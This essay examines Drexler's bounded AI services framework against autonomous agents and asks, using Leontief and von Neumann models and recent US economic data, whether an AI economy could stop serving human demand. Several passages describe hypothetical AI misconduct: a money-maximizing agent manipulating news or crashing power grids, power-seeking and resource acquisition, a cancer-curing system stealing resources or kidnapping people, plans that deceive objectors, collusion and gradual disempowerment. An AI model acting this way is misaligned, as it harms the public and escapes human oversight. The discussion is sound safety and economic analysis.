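# Bounded AI services as a counterpoint to autonomous machine economies

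## Bounded services, autonomous agents and decoupling from human demand

A bounded AI service is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a given task, using limited resources in limited time. An autonomous AI agent pursues an open-ended goal and chooses its own next tasks without a new human request. Writers on the future of AI disagree about which will do most of the work once machines can do nearly any job. The answer bears on whether such an economy would keep producing what people want or could come to produce mainly for itself.

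K. Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier studies of very capable AI had mostly pictured a single machine mind with its own goals. Drexler starts instead from services people already use, such as translation, search and speech recognition, and asks how far the same approach can extend.

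### The three limits

Drexler describes a service as a task that a system performs for a client, and a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Suppose a company asks a system to translate a Polish contract into English. The result is one translated document, and the resources are the computing needed for a text of that length. The work ends when the system delivers the translation, and the system then has no further goal to pursue.

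An AI service limited to one task can still use broad knowledge. Good translation can draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler expects developers to keep adding such knowledge because it improves the product. Google's 2016 translation system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) handled twelve language pairs. The system still only translated, a task Drexler writes as a function from text to text, T :: string → string. On his account, a far more intelligent translator would produce better translations without having wider aims.

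Drexler describes a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), with full access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. The objective has no target sum or end date, and the system can spend its earnings on more computing, so its budget grows as it succeeds. The objective also leaves the methods open. If the system had bet on a falling share price, it could make the bet pay by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It is an autonomous agent because it can take these steps without anyone asking for them.

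The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals leads to the same intermediate ones: survival, preserving the goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration but denies it for bounded tasks, where such pursuits would only waste effort. For example, a translator that stopped to buy servers would finish the contract late and over budget. But a narrow subject does not make a task bounded. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is as narrow a subject as translation, but Minsky's player has no limit on resources or time. Drexler's argument therefore depends on those two limits more than the word "task" suggests.

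A bounded system can still act. "Sell this bicycle for at least $100 by Friday" requires advertising and haggling, but the task has a set result, a small budget and an end. Many of the products that companies market as "agents" are bounded services by the definitions above, because they take an instruction, do a job of several steps and stop. The same model could serve as an autonomous agent if given an open-ended instruction.

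### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a stricter version of the idea eight years before Drexler's report. In an exchange by phone and email about the dangers of advanced AI, he asked the programmer Jaan Tallinn why an AI that could work out the consequences of different actions should not simply report them (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes to a destination and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user, who can follow the route, change it or ignore it.

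Karnofsky called this "tool AI" and defined it more precisely in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of AI. The passage is also online separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both a tool and an agent are programmed to first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

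Tallinn objected that the separation is too easy to undo. Someone could write a short "master" program that queries the tool for the best action, executes it and repeats. His example was a loop that keeps requesting the best data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension would probably be trivial, but expected people to hold back until they were very confident that it was safe. Tallinn put the chance of events going Karnofsky's way below 10 percent. By the end Karnofsky thought their remaining disagreement was more about philosophy and guesses about how people would use AI than about computer science. That seems right, and it makes the dispute partly economic, because whether people add the loop depends on what they gain from it.

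Bostrom's "oracles" date from the same years. In his classification, which Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky, an oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils wishes, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and argued that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky did not want tools counted as oracles. He complained that people discussing oracles imagined a machine that had its own goals and was locked in a box, whereas a tool had no goals. Of Bostrom's types, a bounded service is closest to a genie that grants only small wishes, and the program that makes money is a sovereign.

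Confidence in pure tools later weakened, including Karnofsky's. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. Karnofsky still saw some potential in the tool approach. The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

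Unlike Karnofsky, Drexler allows AI to act. A service may drive the car, provided that the passenger picks the destination. Each service's task is still bounded, and agents become one class of product among many that AI developers can supply. Drexler uses the term comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for a growing set of services that can together do any task, including making new services. If these services can do everything people would want from a self-directed machine, people have little practical reason to build one, though Drexler does not conclude that nobody will. He finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he names "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem.

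### Two things called decoupling

An economy "decoupling" from people can mean that production no longer needs human labour, or that it no longer serves human wants. The first can be called automation. Decoupling here means that a large and growing share of output no longer serves human wants, either directly or eventually. Much ordinary production never reaches a household but still serves people eventually. For example, a factory that makes machine tools sells only to other factories, but they use the tools to make cars that people drive. A rise in trade between companies therefore doesn't prove decoupling.

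An economy can be fully automated without decoupling from human demand. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) describes an economy run entirely by AI that still provides what people want, as shown by their purchases. The condition is that every adjustment to production should move toward more consumption, with each good weighted by its price. Drawing on the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, the paper treats a central plan and a market of profit-seeking firms as essentially equivalent ways to achieve this. It describes the goal but leaves open which procedure would keep a real economy on course for it.

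Purchases are also an uneven measure of wants, because people who lose their wages and have no other income buy nothing, so their wants are not counted. An automated economy that built yachts for a few thousand owners would be grossly unequal, and most people would have good reason to call it a failure. But it would not be decoupled from human demand, because the owners want the yachts. Automation can reduce the number of people whose wants count, and that harm needs its own remedies.

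Giving machines work is different from letting them make economic decisions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any meaningful economic agency to software. The paper's indicators cover AI investment and adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and employment projections, but none records who decided what to produce. The paper notes that a causal test would need comparable data on delegated tasks and on how often humans override the machines. The spread of AI through business, however fast, is therefore weak evidence for or against decoupling from human demand.

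Loss of human control is more closely related to decoupling from human demand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control declines. The paper attributes the danger to firms that keep the gains from automation and shift the worst risks onto others, and it proposes shared means of checking AI work and strict pricing of liability. Such an economy could still deliver what people order, but people would have lost much of their ability to notice if that changed.

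### The worry and the counterclaim

Some writers worry that AI-run firms will come to buy from and sell to each other while human customers matter less and less. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines robot companies with robot workers and robot owners, and suggests that economic loops without humans in them could form by accident. In one example, a battery company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its employees with robots and its chief executive with business software. Each step looks harmless and is good for profit, but removes a person who wanted something besides profit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar scenario, the "Production Web", in which firms cluster because they can deal with each other at machine speed, which no human partner can match. Governments find it hard to step in, because automated industries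 bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals and can leave for a country with laxer rules. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that companies and countries have always needed people, and that this need has limited activity that does little for human well-being. A profitable company made up mainly of AI workers would lack that limit. Other writers call the slow form of this process gradual disempowerment.

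These scenarios describe an economy that no one has observed, and they assume that the machines will keep trading when no person wants the result. Bounded services challenge that assumption, because a service that acts only on request has no wants of its own to produce for. A translation system, for example, translates the contracts it is given and does not commission new ones. Two companies made up entirely of such services could trade as long as orders came in from outside, but both would stand idle once the orders stopped. An economy of such services might employ no one and still produce only what humans had asked for.

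That claim is hard to fault for a single service, but it is less clear that it holds for a whole economy, and Drexler gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that the limits on a service do not bind its client. A company can pursue growth, resources and its own survival without end while using only services that stop on time. The second is that today's global economy already drifts toward better technology and the acquisition of resources because of countless local incentives, and Drexler expects an economy of AI services to do the same. He calls these drifts "tropisms", after the way plants turn toward light, and insists that they do not amount to a will. The absence of a will is reassuring for Drexler's purposes, because it means that the system has no intent to harm anyone, but it is less reassuring about decoupling, which could happen without any such intent.

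Drexler's report grew out of discussions in the AI safety community between 2016 and 2018, and its forty sections deal with runaway self-improvement, collusion between AI systems and the control of superintelligent machines. It lists economic disruption as one of several conventional risks, with job losses and threatened business models as examples. Drexler does not discuss decoupling, and he argues neither that an economy of services would keep serving human wants nor that it might stop. Readers have to assemble the economic argument from parts of the report, and that argument depends on five assumptions.

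1. **Requests begin with humans.** Drexler's clients include other computer programs, and large services routinely call on smaller ones. A human want guides the work only if a person stands somewhere at the start of the orders.
2. **Instructions end.** "Keep the warehouse stocked" can generate purchases for years after anyone last thought about it. Tallinn's master program is the extreme case, a single instruction that never stops asking for the next action.
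3. **Services stay separate.** Drexler argues that a large and varied set of AI systems would find it hard to collude. The same report warns that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.
4. **Humans keep deciding.** Drexler expects machines to take over fast tactical choices and senior people to keep the strategic ones, where quality counts for more than speed. Tallinn had already pointed in 2011 to the pressure on rival groups to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human.
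5. **Suppliers do not make the wants they serve.** AI already helps to make games more addictive, and Drexler sees enormous scope for systems that please the people they harm. An order placed under that kind of influence still comes from a human being, but it is poor evidence of what that person wanted before the supplier got to work.

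## How an economy of comprehensive AI services would work

In Drexler's model, AI services develop new services on demand, because people keep wanting new things and a fixed list of bounded services could not do them all. Some services speed up AI research, and others use the results to build whatever a client asks for.

### Research without a self-improving machine

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured a single system rewriting its own code. Drexler expects the same acceleration to come from ordinary research and development. He assumes that advances in AI will let machines take over human tasks one after another, including the tasks people still do in AI research. The argument leaves open how fast this happens and which tasks go first.

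AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. If one service finds a better training method, developers can use it to build the next generation of systems, including the next system that searches for training methods. Each system stays the same while it works, and developers can test its replacement before they release it. The technology therefore keeps improving without any system modifying itself. By 2017, researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, but people still had to define the range of possibilities to search. Drexler expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time.

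This picture relies on separating skill from learning, which is easier in software than in people, who learn by doing. A developer can train a system, freeze it and release the frozen version, which works without learning anything. Drexler compares this version to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve difficult problems. The developer can also pool experience. If N self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need. The training cost per car also falls to 1/N, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

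Drexler would let basic research run with little human guidance. A better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone builds it into a product, so people can set the objectives and judge the results from outside without slowing the work down. Drexler does not discuss what this implies for decoupling. Each research job is bounded, but the series of jobs has no natural end, and it uses computing that could have served someone directly. Basic research is therefore the part of a service economy furthest from any particular human request. It still serves people indirectly, as a machine-tool factory does, if the improved components end up in products that people want.

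### How much research AI already does

The claim that AI can automate AI research is much easier to test than it was in 2019. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of inference coding tasks, which involve writing the code that runs trained models for users. One likely reason is that checking a training run means answering a narrow question about data already at hand, whereas inference code has to fit into a large system that many people depend on.

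This uneven progress fits Drexler's expectation that automation would arrive task by task rather than through one breakthrough. It also shows why a high success rate on some tasks need not make research as a whole much faster. If AI instantly did the tasks that take up half the time in a research cycle, and the rest took as long as before, the cycle would be only twice as fast. Further gains would depend on automating the remaining tasks.

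The agents in these figures are mostly bounded services, since they work on tasks that researchers give them. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". The loop that Drexler described therefore exists, but people still choose much of what goes into it. By Udinmwen's account, the heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. The company pays because it hopes to sell better products. This is derived demand, in which a firm wants an input because someone wants the firm's output.

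### Matching tasks to services

With thousands or millions of services available, a client needs a way to find the right one. Drexler proposes a "task space", in which similar tasks lie close together. Suppose that a city wants to find cracks in photographs of its bridges. A computer can represent this task as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the kind of work (vision), the subject (concrete and steel), the kind of output (marked images) and requirements such as speed. Every available service has a vector too. A common measure of how well two vectors match is their cosine similarity:

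cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q is the vector for the task and k is the vector for a service. A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, while two random vectors in a high-dimensional space usually score close to 0. The system sends the task to a service with a high score.

Speed should not be an obstacle to matching tasks with services. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Something similar happens inside single AI systems. In one translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, although nobody had assigned them these roles.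 A general market that matches tasks to services this way was still a proposal, and Drexler regards task space as useful for thinking about AI services even if engineers end up using another matching method.

He pictures services as tiles that cover the space of tasks. A narrow service is a small tile, a broad one is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can yet do. If that task is close enough to what an existing service does, developers can adapt the service with some extra training. Otherwise the task goes to a system that specialises in learning new tasks, which needs data and computing before it can deliver anything. Research services support that system and can search for new network designs and training methods. A new kind of request therefore costs more and takes longer the first time, but later clients can reuse the result.

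This cost gives suppliers a reason to build ahead of orders. A company that expects thousands of cities to want crack detection may develop the service before any city asks. Drexler allows for this when he lists human requests, preferences that a system infers, and feedback from earlier use as things that can guide a new service. Ordinary companies also guess what customers will want, and they lose money when they guess wrong. But building ahead means that "on request" describes the use of a service better than its creation.

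### One request, from conversation to deployment

Drexler's example of a complete service is engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river. The town's staff first talk to a conversational service, which accepts ordinary language, sketches, gestures and references to earlier bridges. It turns these into an informal description of what the town seems to want. A second service translates the description into technical specifications, such as span, load and budget, and asks the staff when something is unclear.

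The system then generates and tests designs in a loop. One component proposes a bridge, another simulates how it would behave under crowds and floods, and a third scores it against the specifications. The scoring includes constraints the town never mentioned because they seemed obvious, such as leaving room for boats to pass. Most designs fail, and the system discards them. It stores useful partial designs in a shared library for later projects to use.

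Designs that survive go through screening and comparison with rival proposals before anyone builds the bridge. Experience with the finished bridge then informs later designs. A separate group of services builds and upgrades the design system, so the components that design bridges do not have to improve themselves. None of these services has the task of bringing about a preferred state of the world.

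An orchestrator service coordinates such a process by splitting a request into tasks, assigning them to other services and combining the results. The simulator receives its tasks from software and may never receive one from a person, but its work still traces back to the town. Human judgment is part of the service here, because the purpose is to find out what the town wants. Drexler warns, however, that a system can deliver what people think they want and still leave them worse off.

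In a later essay, *The Platform*, Drexler extends the sequence to the whole economy and divides it into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. AI can speed up every stage. Besides replacing workers with robots, it can design specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. The essay gives the example of an assembly machine that makes only one product but can produce more than 300 million units a year. In the adaptation stage, AI monitors a finished system, finds problems and proposes changes, which may lead to a new round of design and production. Monitoring the town's bridge, for example, can produce repair and redesign jobs for as long as the bridge stands, so the workflow generates some of its own tasks even though it began with a single human request.

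### A task too broad for one service

Some goals are far larger than building a bridge. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares considered a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming people. Depending on how its makers specified the goal, the system might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. To rule out every such outcome, its makers would, in effect, have to define human welfare for it.

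Drexler replies that nobody has to treat the cure as one task. Developing even a single diagnostic test draws on several fields for the idea, the experiments and the data analysis. Other people decide which projects get money, review competing proposals and manage the work. Physicians and patients choose treatments, while regulators, citizens' groups and legislatures set limits. AI systems could take over the technical and managerial jobs one at a time, each with its own standard of success. A service that models protein folding, for example, has to be accurate but doesn't need a theory of human welfare.

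People would oversee some areas especially closely, namely investment, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. Drexler counts this oversight as part of the task because law and professional rules already require it. AI could help by describing the likely effects of each research proposal on people and flagging the few proposals that need careful thought.

This is a convincing answer to the story of the kidnapping machine, since no service has both the goal and the means. But the safety in the example comes largely from medicine's ethics committees, drug regulators and long history of trials. A company could divide an advertising campaign or a trading strategy into bounded tasks just as easily, and far fewer people would have the right to stop it. Dividing the work also leaves the broad goal in place, because a foundation or company that wants to cure cancer still pursues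 that goal for decades and decides what to order next.

### Why bounded tasks should not lead to power-seeking

A translation service would only waste effort by seeking power, and Drexler extends this point to the work of running the service economy. Consulting users, choosing between systems, supplying computing, checking quality and installing upgrades are all jobs that can end. A service "survives" in the sense that people keep using it because it is useful. Similarly, AI systems usually acquire resources by selling something clients value, though Drexler notes that theft and fraud also work.

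The way developers improve a service should add to this effect. People often assume that a more strongly optimised system is more dangerous. Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task restricts a system: a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. In simplified form, a developer might score a system as follows:

score = Q − aR − bE

Q is the quality of the result, R the resources used and E the unwanted effects on people, while a and b are the weights the developer uses to penalise R and E. A translator that used computing time to plan how to influence its users would raise R and possibly E without improving the translation, so training and selection would tend to remove that behaviour.

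The argument depends on the weights on R and E both being large enough. A developer who cares only about quality may give R almost no weight, and E can include only effects that someone has thought to measure or that a model of human approval can predict. Limits on each task also don't limit the size of the economy that performs them. In 2023, Drexler reconsidered his report in light of large language models and noted that pressure to economize does make models smaller and more efficient. But more capable models also attract more demand, so more copies run and total resource use grows.

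Drexler also rejects the idea that a large set of intelligent services must add up to one intelligent agent. That idea draws on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory. It shows that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, the agent acts as though it were maximising expected utility. In symbols, it chooses the action a for which the sum

Σ p(o | a) u(o)

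is largest, where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and u(o) is a number for how much the agent prefers that outcome. The theorem demands less than it may seem to. A system that never does anything satisfies it, and so does a system that acts only once, because a single choice cannot contradict another. Neither of them needs any ambition.

The theorem also covers only one decision-maker. It gives no standard way to combine the utilities of several, and rational agents who interact can reach results that all of them dislike. For example, two suppliers in a price war may both end up poorer, although one company that owned both would have kept prices up. Drexler adds that a client can switch from one service to a competitor, and can pay one service to criticise another's proposals. These options would not exist if all the services were one agent. His warning about unintended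 agent-like behaviour still applies, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures.

By this argument, machines are less likely to plot together, but decoupling does not require a plot. As in the price war, suppliers who each respond sensibly to their rivals may together produce a result that no client asked for.

### Systems that learn or plan while in use

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, was not convinced that advanced systems would keep such short horizons. Shah agreed that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimise over limited periods, and found it unclear how anyone would use them to build a very long-term planner. But if developers applied powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment where planning far ahead brings the best scores, Shah argued, training could produce a long-term planner whether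 or not anyone wanted one. Shah thought Drexler had not engaged enough with this possibility.

Freezing a model offers only partial protection. It stops the parameters from changing, but a frozen system can still make plans and take account of what has happened since it started work. Drexler also concedes that developers can combine learning and action in one system. He thinks keeping them separate will often work better, but this is an engineering claim that could be wrong for some products.

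Shah also suggested how bounded parts could handle a long project. A planner thinks for an hour, delivers a plan and stops, then an executor carries out the next step and stops. But a plan for curing cancer might itself involve gathering money and laboratories for decades, or deceiving anyone likely to object. When another reader pressed this point, Shah accepted that the search for power could reappear in the plan, one level above the services. Shah still expected it to be easier to deal with there, but could not say exactly why.

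One plausible reason is that people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. Drexler makes a related argument in a footnote to *The Platform*, where he writes that producing a grand scheme, even one that would take decades and vast resources to carry out, is a bounded task, and that people will compare most such plans and discard them, as they do with generated images. The planner's task is indeed bounded, but that protects people only if someone examines the plans, and a client in a hurry could connect the planner directly to the executor. So Shah and Drexler disagree less about whether each service stops than about what happens to its output afterwards.

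### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler predicts that AI will continue to develop as a growing range of services, because companies already build it that way and because separate components are easier to test, reuse and improve. He also recommends that developers deliberately keep to this pattern because it is safer. The prediction and the recommendation support each other, since people are more likely to follow safety advice that requires little sacrifice.

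Advice to favour services over general agents would be unnecessary if services were certain to win on cost and quality. Drexler thinks that general agents offer no compelling practical value, but he expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it, because many researchers want to fulfil an old dream. Comprehensive services would make building agents easier, since they include the service of developing new AI systems. He forecasts that powerful services can come before powerful agents, which gives people better tools for dealing with the agents when they arrive.

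Drexler offers no test for distinguishing services from agents, because he sees "no bright line" between them. In his model, services can together do anything, so someone can combine them into a system that behaves like an agent. A regulator who wanted to permit services and forbid agents would have to decide which combinations count as agents. Drexler proposes studying what makes a system dangerous, so that developers know more safe designs. That is sensible advice for engineers, but an economy could still move from services towards agents in small steps without crossing an obvious boundary.

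### After language models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2023 he nevertheless judged that his abstract model of AI services fitted reality quite well. Companies adapt a general model to particular jobs through further training or instructions, and the client still receives a translation or a piece of code. The word "service" describes what a system does for a client, regardless of how many models it uses.

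But language models weakened some of Drexler's reasons to think that services would come well before agents. In the 2019 report, he had argued that a general agent would be harder to build because its makers would have to fit every ability into a single system. By 2023 one model had a wide range of abilities, and Drexler accepted that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively. He still saw less value in general agents than in services, but he now thought that agents might be more directly accessible than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them. He also observed that a language model can play the role of a system with modest aims or one that plans to conquer the world, depending on its instructions.

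Drexler is more confident in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He describes intelligence as a resource rather than a thing, and says that AI systems with many components have become dominant and orchestration has become central. He compares a good arrangement of AI services to how institutions run large projects. Several teams propose plans, decision-makers choose one, and other units carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets while monitors look for problems. No one in such an institution has to understand or control everything, and Drexler thinks the same structure works when AI systems far more capable than people fill most of the roles.

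The essay's evidence for dominance is weaker than its claim. Its footnote quotes a February 2024 post by Berkeley AI Research, which said that the best AI results "increasingly" came from systems with several components. The post describes a trend in leading results, and it was already old when the essay appeared. Coding agents have spread since then, which fits the trend because they combine a model with search, testing and other tools. But the number of components does not determine who sets the tasks. An orchestrator with fifty specialised services under it can carry out one order from a town, or it can run a business indefinitely on the instruction to make money.

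The essay also extends the research loop to design, production and deployment. People can use AI to increase their capacity for all three, then use that capacity to build more, including better AI. Ordinary investment works the same way, since a factory can make parts for another factory. In an economy of AI services, however, the loop could run much faster and through far longer chains of orders between machines. To find out what a given order was for, a person would have to trace the chain back to whoever started it.

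## Tracing machine output back to human requests

A request chain is the series of orders linking a piece of work back to whoever first asked for it. For the town's footbridge, the chain runs from the town's staff to the orchestrator, the simulator, the data centre that supplies the computing, and the power station that supplies the electricity. Someone with all the records could follow it back from the power station to the town.

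Much of the work, however, can't be traced through a single chain of requests. The data centre also serves thousands of other clients, and its owners built it before the town had thought of a bridge, so nobody can say which client caused the purchase of a particular chip. A practical alternative is to divide shared inputs among clients according to what they buy. Economists do this for whole countries with input-output accounting, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s and 1940s. They also use it to estimate how much of a steel mill's pollution to attribute to people who buy cars. The same method could be used to attribute a data centre's computing to its clients.

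### Final and derived demand

Input-output accounting splits each industry's output into two parts. One part meets derived demand, because other producers use it up in making their own goods. The rest goes to final demand, meaning orders for goods and services that no producer uses up in making something else, chiefly consumption and investment. In symbols:

x = Ax + f

Here x lists the gross output of each industry, including everything that industries sell to each other, and f lists the final demand for each industry's product. A is a table of recipes. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that producers need to make one unit of good j, so Ax is the total of all inputs. Solving for x gives Leontief's equation:

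x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1, and the exponent −1 marks the inverse, which works like division. The inverse adds up every link in every chain, because (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. Multiplying the terms by f in order gives the goods that final buyers ordered, then the inputs to those goods, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on until the remaining amounts are negligible.

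### An illustration with two services

In a made-up example, an economy has two automated services, compute and design. Each dollar's worth of design requires $0.50 of compute, and each dollar's worth of compute requires $0.40 of design work on chip layouts and cooling systems. Households order $10 of compute and $60 of design.

The design service needs 30 compute to fill its orders, and the compute service needs 4 design. Those 30 units of compute need another 12 of design, the 4 units of design need another 2 of compute, and so on in shrinking rounds. The rounds add up to a gross output of 50 compute and 80 design:

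| | Used to make compute | Used to make design | Ordered by households | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Design | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

Sixty of the 130 units, or 46 percent, pass between machines. But if households order nothing, f is zero and so is x. All the trade between machines therefore results from household orders.

More extreme recipes give the same result. If each service needed 0.95 of the other, the same household orders would require 1,400 units of gross output, and 95 percent of it would pass between machines. All of that trade would still end when the household orders ended. Such an economy would be wasteful because it would run an enormous amount of machinery for every unit that reached a person. But a chart of AI companies' sales to each other would not show decoupling, since heavy trade between machines can still depend entirely on household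 orders.

The equation assumes that services produce only to order, but real companies often produce goods before anyone orders them. National accounts count unsold goods as an investment by the company that made them, which makes them part of final demand, f. Under this rule, every unit of output in any economy traces to some final demand. Whether the economy still serves people depends on what f contains and whose demand it is.

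### Adding investment

Adding investment orders for 40 compute brings output to 100 compute and 100 design, and 70 of those 200 units (35 percent) trace to investment. Trade between machines only moves from 46 to 45 percent of output, so anyone watching only that figure would miss the shift toward investment.

Statisticians count investment as final demand because the buyer doesn't use up the asset within the year. Economically, though, most investment is delayed derived demand, since a company buys servers this year because it expects to sell something with them later. The 35 percent therefore counts as decoupled only if the new capacity never serves people. One year's accounts cannot show whether it will, because they record the 40 units the same way whether they will run hospital scheduling or only design more servers.

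Several years of accounts can help distinguish investment made ahead of household demand from investment that has decoupled from it. Suppose households keep ordering 10 and 60 while investment orders grow by half each year. The share of output that traces to investment rises from 35 percent to 45, 55 and then 65 percent. If household orders double in the following years, the build-up was early, like railway track laid years before it carries passengers. If household orders never move and the building continues, the economy was decoupling the whole time.

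Part of this uncertainty is avoidable. Some investment only replaces worn-out equipment, and accountants can treat this as a cost of whatever the equipment was making, which moves it from f into A. If 25 of the 40 units replaced servers that had worn out serving households, only 15 would be new capacity, built for future customers who may not come, and the share in question would fall from 35 to 13 percent.

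### Growth without consumers

An economy can in principle expand by reinvesting everything. The mathematician John von Neumann published a model of this in 1937. In it, each production process uses up some goods and makes others. If z lists how intensively each process runs, Az is the goods going in and Bz is the goods coming out, and the aim is to find the largest growth factor α for which

Bz ≥ αAz

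An α of 1.05 means that the economy produces at least 5 percent more of every good than it uses, so every process can expand by 5 percent in the next period. Consumption appears only among the inputs, since workers need food and housing as engines need fuel. Von Neumann assumed that all income beyond those necessities is reinvested in production.

The two services can grow this way without any households. If they start with 112 units of compute and 100 of design, the compute can make 224 units of design and the design can make 250 of compute. Output more than doubles in each round (α is about 2.24), and nobody receives any of it. If households took a fixed share of every round's output, growth would be slower, and at a share of about 55 percent there would be none.

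These numbers overstate how fast the machines could grow because they leave out land, electricity and the years it takes to build a chip factory. Von Neumann also assumed unlimited natural resources. Scarcity would slow the growth, but it would not bring consumers back. Automation would not bring them back either, because the model includes food for people only to support their labor, which automation makes unnecessary. In a related model from 1956, the economist Joan Robinson assumed that workers spend all their wages and owners invest all their profits. If machines replace every worker in that model, consumption disappears and all output is invested. Real owners do consume, but the equations don't require it.

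Profits would not reveal the problem either. In von Neumann's equilibrium, the interest rate equals the growth rate, so every company can earn a return even though no consumer buys anything. A single company making things nobody wants will go bankrupt when its customers leave, but a group of companies that expand together and buy each other's output need not.

The model does not specify who decides to reinvest, and this is the main difficulty for an economy of bounded services. Compute and design are bounded services and cannot order the extra 40 units for themselves, so the orders must come from elsewhere. An owner might prefer buying more machines to consuming more, or a company's managers might pursue growth for its own sake. Someone might have left an instruction to reinvest running, or an autonomous agent might hold the money. If every requester were a person who eventually wanted something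 to consume, von Neumann's economy would still be mathematically possible, but nobody would choose it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an end state much like von Neumann's, in which "almost all economic activity might be directed toward AI operations", such as vast computing infrastructure for goals that mean nothing to people. It starts from the observation that consumer spending has stayed at around 70 percent of US output and pay for labour at around 60 percent. As AI takes over the work, people lose wages and spend less, while AI systems control more resources and make more of the investment decisions. Growth could look excellent throughout, and people might even live as well as before.

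The first half of this argument depends only on automation, which bounded services could bring about. The second half depends on a buyer that spends money on machines when no person wants the result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Such a system would be an autonomous agent.

### Consumption and investment in the US accounts

Household consumption made up 67.6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). GDP leaves out sales between producers, so it corresponds to final demand rather than gross output. In the two-service illustration, GDP is 70 before the investment orders and 110 after them.

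*Shares of gross domestic product*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that private investment fell from 18.6 percent of GDP in 2022 to 17.7 percent in 2025. Three years into the AI boom, investment as a whole had not grown relative to consumption. A low consumption share would not have proved much either. According to Marketplace, consumers accounted for less than half of GDP in 1944, when the government was buying ships and aircraft for the war.

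The mix of investment has changed greatly. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment inside them, at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. He reports that other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on building factories fell by 22 percent after adjustment for construction costs, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. Household spending was $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)*, still about 27 times the spending on data centres and their equipment.

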